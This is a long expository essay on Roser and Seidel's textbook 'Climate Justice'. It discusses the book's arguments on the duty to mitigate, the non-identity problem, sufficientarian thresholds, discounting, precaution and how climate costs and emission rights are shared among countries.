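# Roser and Seidel's "Climate Justice: An Introduction"

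## The book and its case for a duty to act

*Climate Justice* (2017) by Dominic Roser and Christian Seidel is a philosophy textbook about the moral questions that climate change raises. It asks whether people alive today must do anything about climate change, how much they must do, and who should bear the cost. Philosophers call this field climate ethics, or climate justice when the question is what people are entitled to from one another. Roser and Seidel write for students and policymakers with little background in philosophy, and they argue for an answer to each question.

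The Wissenschaftliche Buchgesellschaft in Darmstadt published the German original, *Ethik des Klimawandels*, in 2013 and an expanded second edition in 2015. Ciaran Cronin translated the second edition into English, and the translation includes further revisions and additions that cover the 2015 Paris Agreement. Seidel took the lead on Parts I and III and Roser on Parts II and IV, but they worked out the argument together. According to Routledge, which published the translation, Seidel was then a lecturer in philosophy at Erlangen-Nürnberg, and Roser worked in an Oxford programme on human rights for future generations. The book itself relies a good deal on human rights. Roser has since also written on effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways of doing the most good.

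### The three guiding questions

The opening chapter explains that people ask what governments ought to do about climate change, but not about the moon's orbit, because they cause climate change and can affect its course. By burning fossil fuels and felling forests, people had raised the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air by more than 35 percent from its pre-industrial 280 parts per million, and they can still slow the rise or speed it up.

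Climate science can estimate which concentration of greenhouse gases would probably keep warming below 2°C, but whether people ought to keep it below 2°C is a moral question. Roser and Seidel divide it into three questions: whether we have a duty to do anything at all, if so how much we should do, and how we should distribute these duties. Parts I to III cover one question each. Part IV covers political practice, where some countries ignore their duties and governments trade in emission permits.

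"Climate Justice: An Introduction" uses two cases to show why the answers do not come easily. In one, you cycle home at night across a neighbouring farmer's field and damage his crops. In the other, you take the car, and your exhaust combines with that of countless other people to slowly change the climate, which decades later reduces the harvests of farmers in distant poor countries. Most people condemn the shortcut at once but hesitate over the car. Neugebauer (2014), a theologian who reviewed the German edition for a Swiss church newspaper, lists four features that the book says explain this hesitation. The effects come much later than their causes, they occur in other places, a great many people acting independently produce them together, and nobody knows exactly what they will look like. Each feature removes something we usually rely on when we blame someone, such as a victim who can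 complain or a single culprit.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Routledge quotes Megan Blomfield, who wrote in *Environmental Values* that it covers the core principles comprehensively and is very user-friendly, and Edmond Sanganyado, who found in it "solid ways of turning moral convictions into political solutions". Brandstedt (2017), in *Non-ideal climate justice*, reviewed it with two other books that ask what justice requires when many states fail to do their part. He suspected that even this kind of theory is too far removed from actual negotiations to affect them. Schulz (2014), reviewing the first edition, *Ethik des Klimawandels*, for a journal of spatial planning, praised the substance and the boxes that summarize the arguments, but complained that the text has too few subheadings and breaks and ends abruptly, with no outlook. The English edition closes with a chapter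 called "Looking Back and Checking Up With Reality".

The book is also used in teaching. A German anthology on climate ethics reprints two extracts from it, one on the guiding questions and one on adaptation and climate engineering, alongside texts by Hans Jonas, Pope Francis and Greta Thunberg.

### Doubts about the duty to mitigate

Part I argues that people have a duty to act on climate change. It begins from the claim that unchecked warming will bring poverty, famine, displacement and death, so people should prevent it by cutting greenhouse gas emissions and preserving or enlarging the forests and other sinks that absorb carbon dioxide. Climate ethicists call this mitigation. A sceptic can reject this argument by denying that climate change is a moral problem, that it is the present generation's problem, or that mitigation is the right response.

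A sceptic about the duty to act may say that the science could be wrong, or that warming could do more good than harm. According to Schulz, Roser and Seidel reply to the first objection that the duty not to harm others and to respect their human rights holds under all circumstances, and that gaps in our knowledge of the future do not weaken it and may even strengthen it. This seems broadly right, since someone who may be poisoning a well cannot carry on merely because the test results are not back yet. The same duty also counts against the second objection. If people have a right not to lose their homes or their water supply, a new shipping lane through the Arctic does not cancel the loss, even if humanity gains overall.

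Roser and Seidel compare the second, more fundamental denial to the attitude of someone who hears about starving children on another continent and asks what they have to do with him. Anyone who rejects this indifference to people who are far away needs a reason to accept it toward people who are distant in time.

One such reason might be that future people do not exist. Waldner (2025) sets out the dispute in *Theorien intergenerationeller Gerechtigkeit und die Pflicht zum klimaschonenden Verhalten*, a Vienna thesis on duties to future people. Hillel Steiner holds that having a right means having the power to demand or waive someone's compliance. He concludes that people who are not yet alive have no rights against us, because they can do neither. Jörg Tremmel answers that babies and coma patients cannot do either, yet few people would say they have no rights. A case from the British philosopher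 Derek Parfit also suggests that we can have duties to people who do not yet exist. A careless technician leaves a fault in a tank, which leaks 200 years later and causes a catastrophe. None of the victims was alive when he was careless, yet the harm to them plainly counts against what he did.

### The non-identity problem

Unlike the technician's carelessness, which had no influence on who would be living near the tank, climate policy influences who will live in the future. This creates what Corvino calls the thorniest philosophical dilemma in the debate about how ambitious mitigation should be.

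In a passage that Waldner quotes, Roser and Seidel describe a difficulty for the duty to mitigate. The duty seems to rest on the thought that some future people will be worse off without mitigation than they would have been with it. That comparison makes sense only if the same people exist in both scenarios, and they will not. Who exists depends on which egg and sperm met, and therefore on when a couple conceived. According to Parfit, a couple who conceived more than a month earlier or later would have had a different child. A large change in energy policy alters where people work, where they live and whom they meet, and after a century or two it will have produced an entirely different population.

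Parfit's example compares two policies. Under Depletion, a community uses up its resources, lives better for a while and leaves later generations a lower quality of life. Under Conservation, it limits its use of resources. To illustrate with invented numbers, let zero be the quality of a life only just worth living, and suppose that people alive in 200 years will be at 80 under Conservation and 40 under Depletion. Maria, one of the people at 40, can't complain that Depletion made her worse off. Had the community chosen Conservation, her parents would never have met, and somebody else would be living at 80. Her only alternative was never to exist, and her life is worth living. The same is true of everyone in her generation, so Depletion is worse for nobody and better for the people who chose it. If an act can be wrong only by making a particular person worse off, Depletion is not wrong.

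Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so some step must be faulty. Parfit rejected the assumption that what is bad must be bad for someone. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Philosophers call such a principle impersonal because it compares states of the world regardless of whether anyone in particular loses. By this principle, Depletion is clearly worse. Cases where the number of people also differs are harder. Judging outcomes by total well-being, for instance, can favour a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one that lives well, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

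Before the book appeared, Roser had worked out another reply with Meyer. *Enough for the Future* (Meyer and Roser 2009) keeps the idea that wrongs are wrongs to someone but changes the idea of harm. On the usual understanding, an act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been had the agent never affected her. Meyer and Roser add a threshold notion, on which an act also harms a person if it causes her life to fall below a level of well-being to which she has a claim. This second kind of harm can be identified without comparing her life with a world in which she does not exist. On their combined view, an act harms a person if it meets either condition, so the usual notion still applies where it works, for instance between people already living. They argue that the threshold should be set at what is enough for a person (a sufficientarian standard).

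With the threshold at 50, Depletion harms Maria, and it harms everyone else who lives at 40.

The book gives essentially the same answer. In the lines that Waldner quotes, Roser and Seidel write that how well people fare above a certain threshold often matters less, morally, than whether they can reach it at all. If our actions prevent people from reaching it, it makes no difference exactly who those people are. They give the example of a scientist who sends highly toxic substances into the atmosphere by rocket, timed to spread over the Earth in 200 years and kill many people. It would be absurd for him to defend himself by saying that he does not know the victims' names.

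The rocket example, though, is closer to Parfit's tank than to Depletion, because nothing in it makes the victims' existence depend on the launch. Anja Karnein offers a case, which Waldner also reports, where the victims' existence does depend on the harmful act. A fertility doctor plants a time bomb in a kindergarten. Agitated by what she has done, she implants different embryos from the ones she had meant to use, and those embryos grow into the children whom the bomb kills. The children would not have existed if she had not planted the bomb, but few people will think this excuses her.

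Critics make two main complaints about the threshold. Tremmel thinks it looks ad hoc, a new definition of "harm" whose only purpose is to make the problem go away. Axel Gosseries, whose work Roser and Seidel recommend in their reading list for Part I, also rejects the move, which Unruh (2024) describes as the "new grammar strategy". This complaint is stronger against the 2009 paper than against the book, whose wording doesn't require a new sense of "harm". The book needs only the claim that a policy wrongs people by denying them something they are entitled to, which it can do without leaving them worse off. In James Woodward's example, also in Waldner's thesis, an airline refuses to sell a black man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him.

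The other, more serious complaint is about where the threshold lies. Karnein asks for a clear account of which hardships people have a right to be spared. On any such account, losses above the threshold do not count as harm. Suppose that Depletion leaves people at 60 when they might have been at 80. Nobody falls below the threshold of 50, so nobody is harmed. Meyer and Roser accept this implication in a case about parents. A woman who conceives now will have a child with a slight handicap and a good life, while after three months of treatment she could have a different, healthy child. They say she may have good reasons to wait, but she does not owe it to the child she would have now. Parfit's own version of Depletion also involves losses above the threshold, since he supposed that even after the great decline people would be much better off than we are. The threshold therefore does not solve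 his original puzzle. It does help with climate change, but only to the extent that warming threatens to push people into hunger and early death.

Hourdequin, in *Intergenerational Ethics and Climate Change*, objects that the whole discussion is framed by what she calls generational individualism. Philosophers picture generations as separate parties with potentially opposed interests, then struggle to explain why one should give anything to the other. She would start from a community that runs through time and whose members flourish together. This helps somewhat with the non-identity problem, since a community such as a university or a town can have a stake in its future whoever its later members turn out to be. Her objection applies less to the book than one might expect because, as Neugebauer notes, the book also appeals to a community of solidarity across generations. But the idea does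 not obviously support a duty to outsiders. The farmers who lose their harvest in the car example live in remote countries, and a nation can care deeply about its own grandchildren while ignoring those of the farmers.

### Adaptation and climate engineering

A sceptic may accept all this and still ask why emissions have to fall. Communities could instead adapt, which means reducing the harm a changed climate does, for example by building dykes. Or they could try climate engineering, a deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate system to counter warming, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper air. Either looks easier than cutting emissions in one respect, since a country can build its own dykes, for instance, without a world treaty.

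According to Schulz, Roser and Seidel reply that mitigation is morally better than adaptation or geoengineering, that both alternatives carry risks, and that neither may replace it. A measure is not the one duty requires just because it is easier to agree on or carry out. This last point is sound, but it only removes an argument for the alternatives. The positive case for mitigation has to rest on the argument from risk, which depends on a comparison, since cutting emissions also has costs, some of which could fall on the poor. Two considerations support their view. First, both alternatives leave the cause in place, so dykes have to grow with the sea and particles need constant renewal for as long as the gases stay in the air. Second, the people who would suffer if a dyke broke or spraying stopped are mostly not those who chose to rely on it.

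These arguments leave room for adaptation as a supplement to mitigation. Some warming has already happened, and Roser and Seidel later call on richer countries to help the people it affects adapt. Jamieson's *Adaptation, Mitigation, and Justice*, also on their reading list, defends the same combination. Climate engineering is more controversial. The reading list for Part I includes an essay by Stephen Gardiner, who doubts that "arming the future" with such techniques is the lesser evil, and one by Gregor Betz that examines the case for researching them.

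### What grounds the duty

Neugebauer thinks the book succeeds on the whole, but he objects that Part I is structured to defend the duty to mitigate almost entirely by rebutting arguments against it. When he looks for a positive reason, he finds the remark that the duty to leave our descendants at least enough hardly needs justification, which he calls meagre. Roser and Seidel say they will examine whether we have a duty to act, but they assume from the start that we do.

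Roser and Seidel could fairly reply that nearly everyone already believes it is wrong to kill strangers or ruin their harvests for one's own convenience. If so, the positive reason to act is in place before the book begins, and the open question is whether some peculiarity of climate change suspends it. Rebutting the candidates one by one is then the right procedure. But Neugebauer has also identified a weakness in this reply. The book introduces everyday morality as a guide to what is near in time, then a few pages later draws on it to support solidarity with people in the distant future. If everyday morality is unreliable about the distant future, it cannot be evidence of what we owe the people who will live then.

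The appeal to human rights solves part of this problem. People have human rights simply because they are people, so their date of birth is no better reason to exclude them than their birthplace, and we can see this without feeling close to them. Neugebauer replies that the appeal only moves the burden of proof onto human rights, whose own difficulties the book treats briefly. One of these is again the non-identity problem. Nobody could have fulfilled Maria's right to a decent life, because the policy that violates it is also the reason she exists. Parfit thought that most people in her position would rather waive the right than never have existed. Woodward replies that it can be wrong to create rights that are bound to go unfulfilled, and that a victim's lack of regret does not excuse the violation. If he is right, human rights can ground the duty. But they do so through a threshold, a minimum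 that everyone may claim, so the argument from human rights and the reply to the non-identity problem succeed or fail together.

Berkey (2016), in *Human rights, harm, and climate change mitigation*, tests several attempts to explain the duty to mitigate by human rights or harm alone. He finds that they either cannot support a duty as strong as the one most people believe in or have implausible consequences elsewhere. For example, with the invented numbers and a threshold of 50, a policy that leaves people at 60 instead of 80 violates no one's rights. Raising the threshold to 70 would make that policy a violation, but it would also mean that parents violate their child's rights by having a child with a perfectly good life at 60. Berkey concludes that impersonal considerations like Parfit's must play a prominent part in the explanation.

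Roser and Seidel can concede much of this and still keep their answer to the first question. They list famine, displacement and death among the effects of warming, and the appeal to rights can support a duty to prevent these without relying on impersonal principles. It does not support a duty where warming would leave later people comfortable but poorer than they might have been, so anyone who believes in a duty to mitigate even then needs another reason for it.

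## How much is owed to future generations

In Part II, Roser and Seidel ask how ambitious climate policy must be. Cutting emissions costs people money now, while most of the benefit goes to people who will live later, so the answer depends on what one generation owes the next. Roser and Seidel consider whether we should leave our descendants as much as we have, more, or only enough. They conclude that we owe them at least enough, meaning that we must protect their human rights, and that we may owe them as much as we have.

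### As much, more or enough

According to Schulz, one argument in "Climate Justice: An Introduction" is that people who have received a rich inheritance from their ancestors must pass on at least as much. They may live off what the earth yields, but they must leave the capital undiminished.

Equality gives odd results, though, if it is the whole standard. Meyer and Roser point out that a generation living in misery could meet it by leaving its children in the same misery, even if it could have saved enough to lift them out. Many of the usual reasons for wanting equality also don't apply between people who never meet. One such reason is that large gaps in wealth within a country can let the rich dominate the poor. But no redistribution will change the fact that people living now have power over those who will live in 2300, who have none over them. It is also hard to know what equality would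 require, because how well off people are in 2300 will depend on technologies that nobody has invented and on how they choose to live. We can predict much more safely that they will need food, water and health.

The demand to leave future generations more is often based on adding up benefits. If policy should maximize well-being, a small gain to each of a great many future people can justify a large sacrifice now. Rendall (2011), in *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, quotes a calculation by the economist William Nordhaus about the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change. According to Nordhaus, the review's assumptions would justify cutting average consumption for one year from $6,600 to $2,900 to prevent a drop from $87,000 to $86,900 that begins in two centuries and lasts forever. Even if benefits to the worse off get extra weight, which philosophers call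 the priority view, enough small gains to well-off people will still outweigh a large sacrifice by poorer people. Meyer and Roser find the priority view plausible among people alive at the same time but reject it between generations for this reason.

A standard of enough avoids both problems. Meyer and Roser hold that justice requires only that future people have enough, and that any reason to leave them more must come from something other than justice. But the book allows that equality may also matter. On the previous section's invented scale, where 50 is enough, people at 60 would then have a complaint against a generation that lived at 80.

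Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, agrees that everyone must have enough but objects to stopping there. She counts Meyer and Roser among those who set no further limits on using up nature once present and future people have enough. She holds that need is the best excuse for damaging the environment, and that people with much more than enough lack that excuse. Her view would condemn luxury emissions even if the people they harm still have enough.

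### Weak and strong sufficientarianism

Meyer and Roser distinguish two views on how much weight to give people below the threshold of having enough. In weak sufficientarianism, benefits to people below the threshold get extra weight, which increases the worse off those people are. The extra weight shrinks to nothing at the threshold, and above it a benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Strong sufficientarianism gives people below the threshold absolute priority, so no gain to people above it, however large or widespread, can outweigh a gain to someone below. Among people on the same side of the threshold, the size of a benefit and the number of people it reaches still count.

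Suppose a government can raise either a village's well-being from 40 to 45 or a continent's from 70 to 75, and only the village is below the threshold for having enough. Weak sufficientarianism favours the continent if enough people live there, while strong sufficientarianism favours the village however many people live on the continent. Meyer and Roser choose the strong version between generations because under the weak version, as under the priority view, benefits to enough better-off people can outweigh benefits to the worse-off.

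The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that any such line is arbitrary. Moving someone from 49 to 51 barely changes her life, yet it takes away her absolute priority. "Doing badly" usually means a vague range of conditions, and no point in that range seems to matter so much.

Meyer and Roser reply by distinguishing needs from wishes. If one person needs something that another merely wants, we should normally meet the need. The need has priority because the person would be badly off without it, so anyone who accepts the distinction already accepts that some level of well-being has special importance. They offer this only as a sketch and admit that they still have to say which activities or goods a good enough life requires. Casal adds a reason to think needs suit a threshold. Someone who has eaten enough needs no more food, whereas money and happiness can always increase, so any cut-off on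 those scales looks arbitrary.

The reply shows that a threshold makes sense, but not that it is sharp. Hunger does not end at an exact number of calories, yet giving absolute priority to people below the threshold makes its exact location important. The book's appeal to human rights gives the threshold some content, since people can agree on a right to food or water more easily than on a number. The remaining vagueness may matter little for climate policy, because people facing famine or forced displacement fall below any plausible threshold.

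### Discounting

Economists usually approach the question differently. They express the costs and benefits of a policy in money and reduce those that come later by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. A standard formula for it is

r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the discount applied to a benefit only because it comes later. Yearly growth in consumption per person is g, and η (eta) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar for someone who consumes twice as much counts half as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. A higher η therefore gives more weight to inequality.

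At an annual discount rate r, a future harm is divided by 1 + r once for each year until it occurs to give its value today. A harm of $1 million in 100 years therefore counts for about $249,000 today at 1.4 percent, the rate associated with the Stern Review, and about $4,700 at 5.5 percent, a rate associated with Nordhaus. Spending $100,000 today to prevent that harm would be well worth it at Stern's rate but not at Nordhaus's.

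Stern's rate is 0.1 percent for pure time preference plus 1.3 percent for growth (η = 1, g = 1.3 percent). Nordhaus's is 1.5 percent for pure time preference plus 4 percent for growth (η = 2, g = 2 percent). Most of the gap comes from the growth term, since dropping pure time preference from Nordhaus's rate raises his figure only to about $19,800.

On a view based on rights, pure time preference is never justified, because a person's date of birth does not affect her rights. *Human Rights, Climate Change, and Discounting* (Caney 2008) rejects five arguments for discounting the rights that climate change threatens. Some economists discount because present people would otherwise have to sacrifice too much for the future. According to Rendall, Caney replies that maximizing total well-being is too demanding in general, and that discounting does not address this general problem.

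The growth term is harder to dismiss, because an extra dollar matters less to rich people. A rights-based view can accept it for luxuries but not for the rights themselves, since, as Rendall notes, rich people deserve protection from poison and lethal heat as much as poor people do. The term also assumes that growth will continue. If warming shrank consumption by 1 percent a year, with η at 2 and no pure time preference, r would be −2 percent, and the same harm would count as about $7.5 million today.

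Roser discussed discounting in a 2009 paper, *The Discount Rate*. According to Rendall, Roser saw that even if the poor are given extra weight, the luxuries of many well-off people can still outweigh the needs of a few poor ones, and he thought the duty to guarantee every generation a minimum was much clearer. *Climate Justice* also covers discounting. Its conclusion that we owe people at least enough similarly implies that a discount rate may help to compare investments once everyone's rights are secure, but should not be used to decide whether to secure them.

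Some philosophers defend discounting well-being itself. Minz Woo, in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, argues that this is rational because society may have changed radically by the time future generations live. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, explores a case based on family ties, which weaken with every generation. Neither argument seems strong enough to justify discounting rights. The possibility that society will change so much that our emissions no longer hurt anyone makes harm less likely, but it doesn't make a violation that does occur less important. Family ties may permit us to do more for our own children, but farmers in distant countries have a claim not to lose their harvests even though they are not related to us.

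Caney faces a harder question about how much we must spend to protect a right. If rights always come first, we might have to spend without limit to prevent a single violation. *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* criticizes his approach and bases the right against climate harm on several considerations, including overall levels of advantage and the well-being of the worst off. This kind of account lets us weigh costs, but we have to give up the simple claim that rights come first.

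### Why uncertainty strengthens the duty

Roser and Seidel argue that uncertainty about the effects of emissions calls for more ambitious mitigation. An example with invented numbers shows how this can follow if future people are owed enough, but no more. Suppose that enough is 50, and that one policy leaves people at 60 for certain, while another has an even chance of leaving them at 20 or at 100. Both policies average 60, but the second may leave people 30 points short. The chance of reaching 100 does not make up for this, because nobody has a right to 100.

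In an unpublished 2009 manuscript that Rendall cites, Roser considered a rule that minimizes the probability of rights violations, possibly weighted by their severity. The weighting can change which policy is preferable. Suppose the threshold is 50, the safe policy leaves people at 45, and the gamble leaves them at 20 or 70 with equal probability. Without weighting, the gamble is preferable because it halves the chance that people fall short. But it also triples the average shortfall, from 5 points to 15, so weighting by severity could make the safe policy preferable.

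*Climate Justice* also proposes that we aim for rising well-being, so that later generations still have enough if things go worse than we expect. Suppose that 50 points of well-being is enough and that our forecasts can be wrong by 20. A policy that aims at 50 may then leave people at 30, while one that aims at 75 leaves them with at least 55.

### Precaution and missing probabilities

Chapter 8 of the book connects uncertainty with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious harm before that harm is certain. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

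Philosophers often defend such rules by saying that we lack probabilities. They speak of "risk" when we can assign probabilities to outcomes, as with dice, and of "uncertainty" when we cannot. Under uncertainty we cannot calculate an option's average outcome, so some recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses an example to show why the rule needs limits. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin requires the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases where we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could realistically lead to unacceptable outcomes.

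Roser's *The Irrelevance of the Risk-Uncertainty Distinction* (2017) argues that a lack of probabilities cannot justify precaution, because we almost always have some. A probability can be an objective feature of the world, a measure of how strongly the evidence supports a claim, or a person's degree of belief. Roser argues that the last two are the ones that matter for policy, and that they are nearly always available. They may rest on little evidence, but ignoring them wastes information. He compares ignoring them to a pilot with poor eyesight closing her eyes.

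*Risk and uncertainty*, an online essay that quotes the paper at length, supports him with an example. Nobody knows how many people a future virus will kill, but everyone can tell that a death toll below a million is more likely than one above a trillion, which is more than the world's population.

Roser also argues that maximin itself relies on probabilities. Humanity could conceivably die out under any climate policy, so if every possible outcome counts, maximin ranks all the policies equally. Defenders such as Gardiner respond by considering only realistic outcomes, but calling an outcome realistic means judging that it is not highly improbable. Treating all outcomes as equally likely does not help either, because their probabilities then depend on how we divide them up. Warming above 3°C gets a probability of one half if the only other outcome is warming below 3°C, but one third if we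 split the lower range in two. Roser concedes that maximin might still be a useful rule of thumb, since people handle probabilities badly in practice.

However, he thinks we should follow precautionary intuitions even when we have probabilities, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*. The subtitle of his 2020 chapter "Don't Look Too Far", listed in the University of Fribourg's *Publications by Dominic Roser*, presents rights as a rationale for the precautionary principle. The example of a safe 60 and a gamble between 20 and 100 suggests how rights could justify precaution. Its probabilities are exact, but the safe policy is still better if violating people's rights is worse than failing to give them an equally large benefit beyond what they have a right to. This reasoning also fits the order of the book, where precaution comes directly after the chapter on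 leaving enough.

Other philosophers justify precaution without rights. Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, would put more weight on a policy's worse possible consequences while still counting the better ones. If the bad outcome of that gamble gets a weight of 70 percent instead of 50, for example, the gamble is worth only 44. Her approach needs no threshold and accounts for the costs of precaution, but it needs a reason for choosing one weight over another. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, appeal to contemporary societies' wish to avoid what is morally unacceptable. This seems a weak basis for protecting future generations, because their protection would depend on people today having the right wishes.

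### Insurance against catastrophic warming

Rendall applies similar reasoning to extreme warming, in answer to the objection that we should not have to make sacrifices for our descendants because they will probably be richer than we are. Someone with a well-paid job may expect to leave his family a fortune, but he should still buy life insurance, because an early death and a market crash could leave them penniless. The premiums reduce the fortune but protect the family from ruin, and deep emission cuts do much the same for later generations.

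The economist Martin Weitzman estimated in 2009 that the chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries was roughly 5 percent, though he called such figures crude. Rendall's argument requires only that the risk be significant. He wants to minimize expected deprivation, which depends on what share of all present and future people are at risk, how likely they are to fall below the threshold, and how badly off they would then be. Because a catastrophe could affect people for centuries, even a small chance of one adds greatly to expected deprivation. The cost of reducing that risk is modest by comparison, since Nordhaus put the cost of ambitious mitigation at about 1.5 percent of world income.

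This brings back some of the trouble with large numbers that Meyer and Roser wanted to avoid. Rendall says that a significant risk of permanent impoverishment outweighs even a high probability that parts of the world will stay poor for several more generations. If rich countries refused to pay, he would accept emission cuts at the expense of poor ones, although he calls this deeply unfair. He also acknowledges the worry that we might have to give up nearly everything we have to avoid tiny probabilities of disaster. He replies that, for climate change, rich countries can afford to prevent both poverty and catastrophe.

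He would make this easier by letting future people share the cost. Public debt can move the burden from today's taxpayers to tomorrow's, although the present generation as a whole cannot borrow from the future, because every loan comes out of today's resources. Governments can also invest less in other things. Schulz reports that Roser and Seidel also think long-term public debt might be a justified way to pay for climate protection. Such debt need not conflict with the argument from inheritance. If a stable climate is part of the capital we must hand on, people who inherit it along with some debt may still receive as much as we did.

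### Inequality in the present

Comparing whole generations can hide the differences within them. Roser and Seidel argue that global inequality also supports more ambitious mitigation, and another invented example shows one way it can. Suppose that half the world now lives at 90 and half at 40. In a century, without warming, the richer half would be at 120 and the poorer half at 55, but warming reduces the poorer half to 45. The average still rises from 65 to 82.5, so a discount rate based on average growth gives the loss less weight, even though the loss pushes half of humanity below 50.

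Inequality also affects what we can ask of people today. Poor people can object that they have urgent needs, but rich people can pay for mitigation and still have enough. Rendall, citing the economist Thomas Schelling, adds that much of the global South is likely to be poor decades from now, so when rich countries pay, the money still benefits people who are on average worse off.

Schelling and others have used the same facts to argue against mitigation. If the aim is to help the poor, the money might do more good fighting malaria or helping poor countries adapt. Rendall replies that we cannot be sure such investments will reach the people whom warming harms, since we or our children might spend the money on something else. One could also reply, based on the book's appeal to rights, that benefits for some people do not cancel the harm done to others. But Rendall doubts that the difference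 between harming and failing to help matters that much. If the same resources could protect ten people from climate change or save a thousand from malaria, he finds it hard to believe that we must choose the ten. The argument from inequality is therefore strongest if rich countries pay for mitigation by consuming less rather than by cutting what they spend on the poor.

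## Who should bear the costs

Part III is about how to divide the effort among people alive today, above all between rich and poor countries. This includes dividing the cost of climate policy, such as new power stations, sea walls and help for people whom warming has already hurt. It also includes dividing the right to emit the carbon dioxide that the atmosphere can still take before warming passes an agreed limit. Of the five principles Roser and Seidel discuss, the polluter pays, beneficiary pays and ability-to-pay principles mostly concern costs, while grandfathering and emissions egalitarianism concern emission rights.

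An invented example shows how much some of these principles differ. Countries A, B and C must share a cost of 100 and a limited stock of emission rights. A is small and rich, while C is large and nobody there has any income above the poverty line.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past emissions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of income above the poverty line | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Share of population | 10% | 20% | 70% |
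| Pays under the polluter pays principle | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Pays under the ability-to-pay principle | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Emission rights under grandfathering | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Emission rights under equal shares | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The two ways of sharing costs differ by only 10, but those 10 fall on people who are already poor. The two ways of sharing emission rights differ much more. A person in A gets 42 times as many rights as a person in C under grandfathering, but the same number under equal shares.

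Judges now face this problem too. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Fair Share in Greenpeace Bonaire* (2026), the International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both treat 1.5°C as the benchmark for states' climate obligations. Domestic courts must review whether a state is doing enough, even though nobody has settled how to divide the remaining emissions among states.

### Grandfathering and equal shares

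Grandfathering allots future emission rights in proportion to past emissions. The best argument for it is that people in rich countries bought houses, trained for jobs and built up industries when nobody limited emissions, and a sudden cut would upset expectations they formed in good faith. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) argue that such expectations can be legitimate under certain conditions.

But this is at most a reason to give people time to adjust. It does not show that someone who has emitted six times the average may go on doing so, an inference Meyer and Roser rejected in a 2006 paper on emission rights. The subtitle of the chapter on grandfathering, "To Those Who Have, More Shall Be Given", sums up the main objection.

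Emissions egalitarianism gives every person an equal share of emissions. The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued for it in 1991, reasoning that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is a global commons and that nobody has a special claim to it because nobody made it.

Supporters disagree about whether past emissions should count. Peter Singer would ignore them and divide what remains, while Eric Neumayer would subtract a country's past emissions from its quota. Suppose that the three countries have emitted 100 units and may emit another 100. On Neumayer's approach, A's share is a tenth of all 200 units, or 20, but it has already used 60, so it would have to buy 40 units from the others before it could emit any more. *Equality, justice and feasibility*, which Seidel wrote with Fabian Schuppert about a German proposal for national budgets that are equal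 per head, warns that emissions egalitarianism is much more complex than it first appears.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Climate Justice* raises a more basic objection to an equal right to emit. People want warm homes, food and transport, not emissions for their own sake. If two people live equally well, one on coal and the other on solar power, the second has no complaint about emitting less. Future people are a further difficulty, because counting them as equal claimants shrinks each person's share to almost nothing, and leaving them out needs a justification. Both difficulties suggest that people are owed energy and food, and that an equal right to emit is at best a rough substitute while most energy still comes from fossil fuels.

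### Polluters who are dead or did not know

The polluter pays principle has the most familiar justification, since we generally expect people to clean up their own mess. But in the example, C must pay 10 under this principle, although its people emitted only to meet basic needs and have nothing to spare. The other well-known difficulties are that many past emitters are dead and many could not have known they were doing harm.

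Axel Gosseries concludes in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (2023) that emissions from before 1990 should not affect anyone's climate duties today. He chose 1990 because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, published its first report that year. Countries that industrialized early gain a great deal from this cut-off. Suppose that 40 of A's 60 units date from before 1990, 10 of B's 30 and none of C's. If only later emissions counted, A would pay 40 instead of 60, B would pay 40 instead of 30, and C would pay 20 instead of 10.

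Gosseries argues that people are not responsible for what others did before they were born, much as the law does not hold us liable for acts we had no duty to supervise. Caney (2024), in *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past*, replies that the date of birth cannot be what matters. Suppose Martha lived from 1940 to 2020 and Angharad was born in 1970. If Angharad need not pay for what Martha emitted in 1960, it is hard to see why she should pay for what Martha emitted in 2000. Gosseries's premise therefore goes further than he says, because it also rules out holding individuals responsible for what others emitted after they were born.

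For companies it rules out much less, because many oil firms are older than any living person. They also knew about the problem earlier. Historians have found that Total and ExxonMobil were aware of it in the 1970s, and the president of the American Petroleum Institute told its members about an official warning in 1965. Caney would also charge agents for more than their own emissions. A company that blocks renewable energy, or a planner who designs a city where everyone has to drive, contributes to the problem by leading other people to emit more.

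Countries also outlive their citizens, so some philosophers conclude that Britain should pay now for its past emissions. Caney is sceptical, noting that much of what we call a country's emissions comes from particular firms and from people who choose to fly on holiday. He thinks citizens can be held responsible for their state's energy policy only if they had an equal and meaningful say in it, free of manipulation and corporate control, and the policy served everyone impartially. Britain's coal policy in 1850 would fail this test because most adults could not vote, and many recent policies would probably fail it too.

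### Beneficiaries

The beneficiary pays principle seems to avoid these difficulties. The mill owners of 1850 are dead, but the people who still benefit from their railways, cities and capital can pay. Gosseries, who helped make the principle influential with a 2004 paper on the book's reading list for Part III, now rejects it. He argues that inheriting the benefits of other people's wrongdoing is a matter of luck, and he sees no reason to treat it differently from inheriting oil fields or a good harbour.

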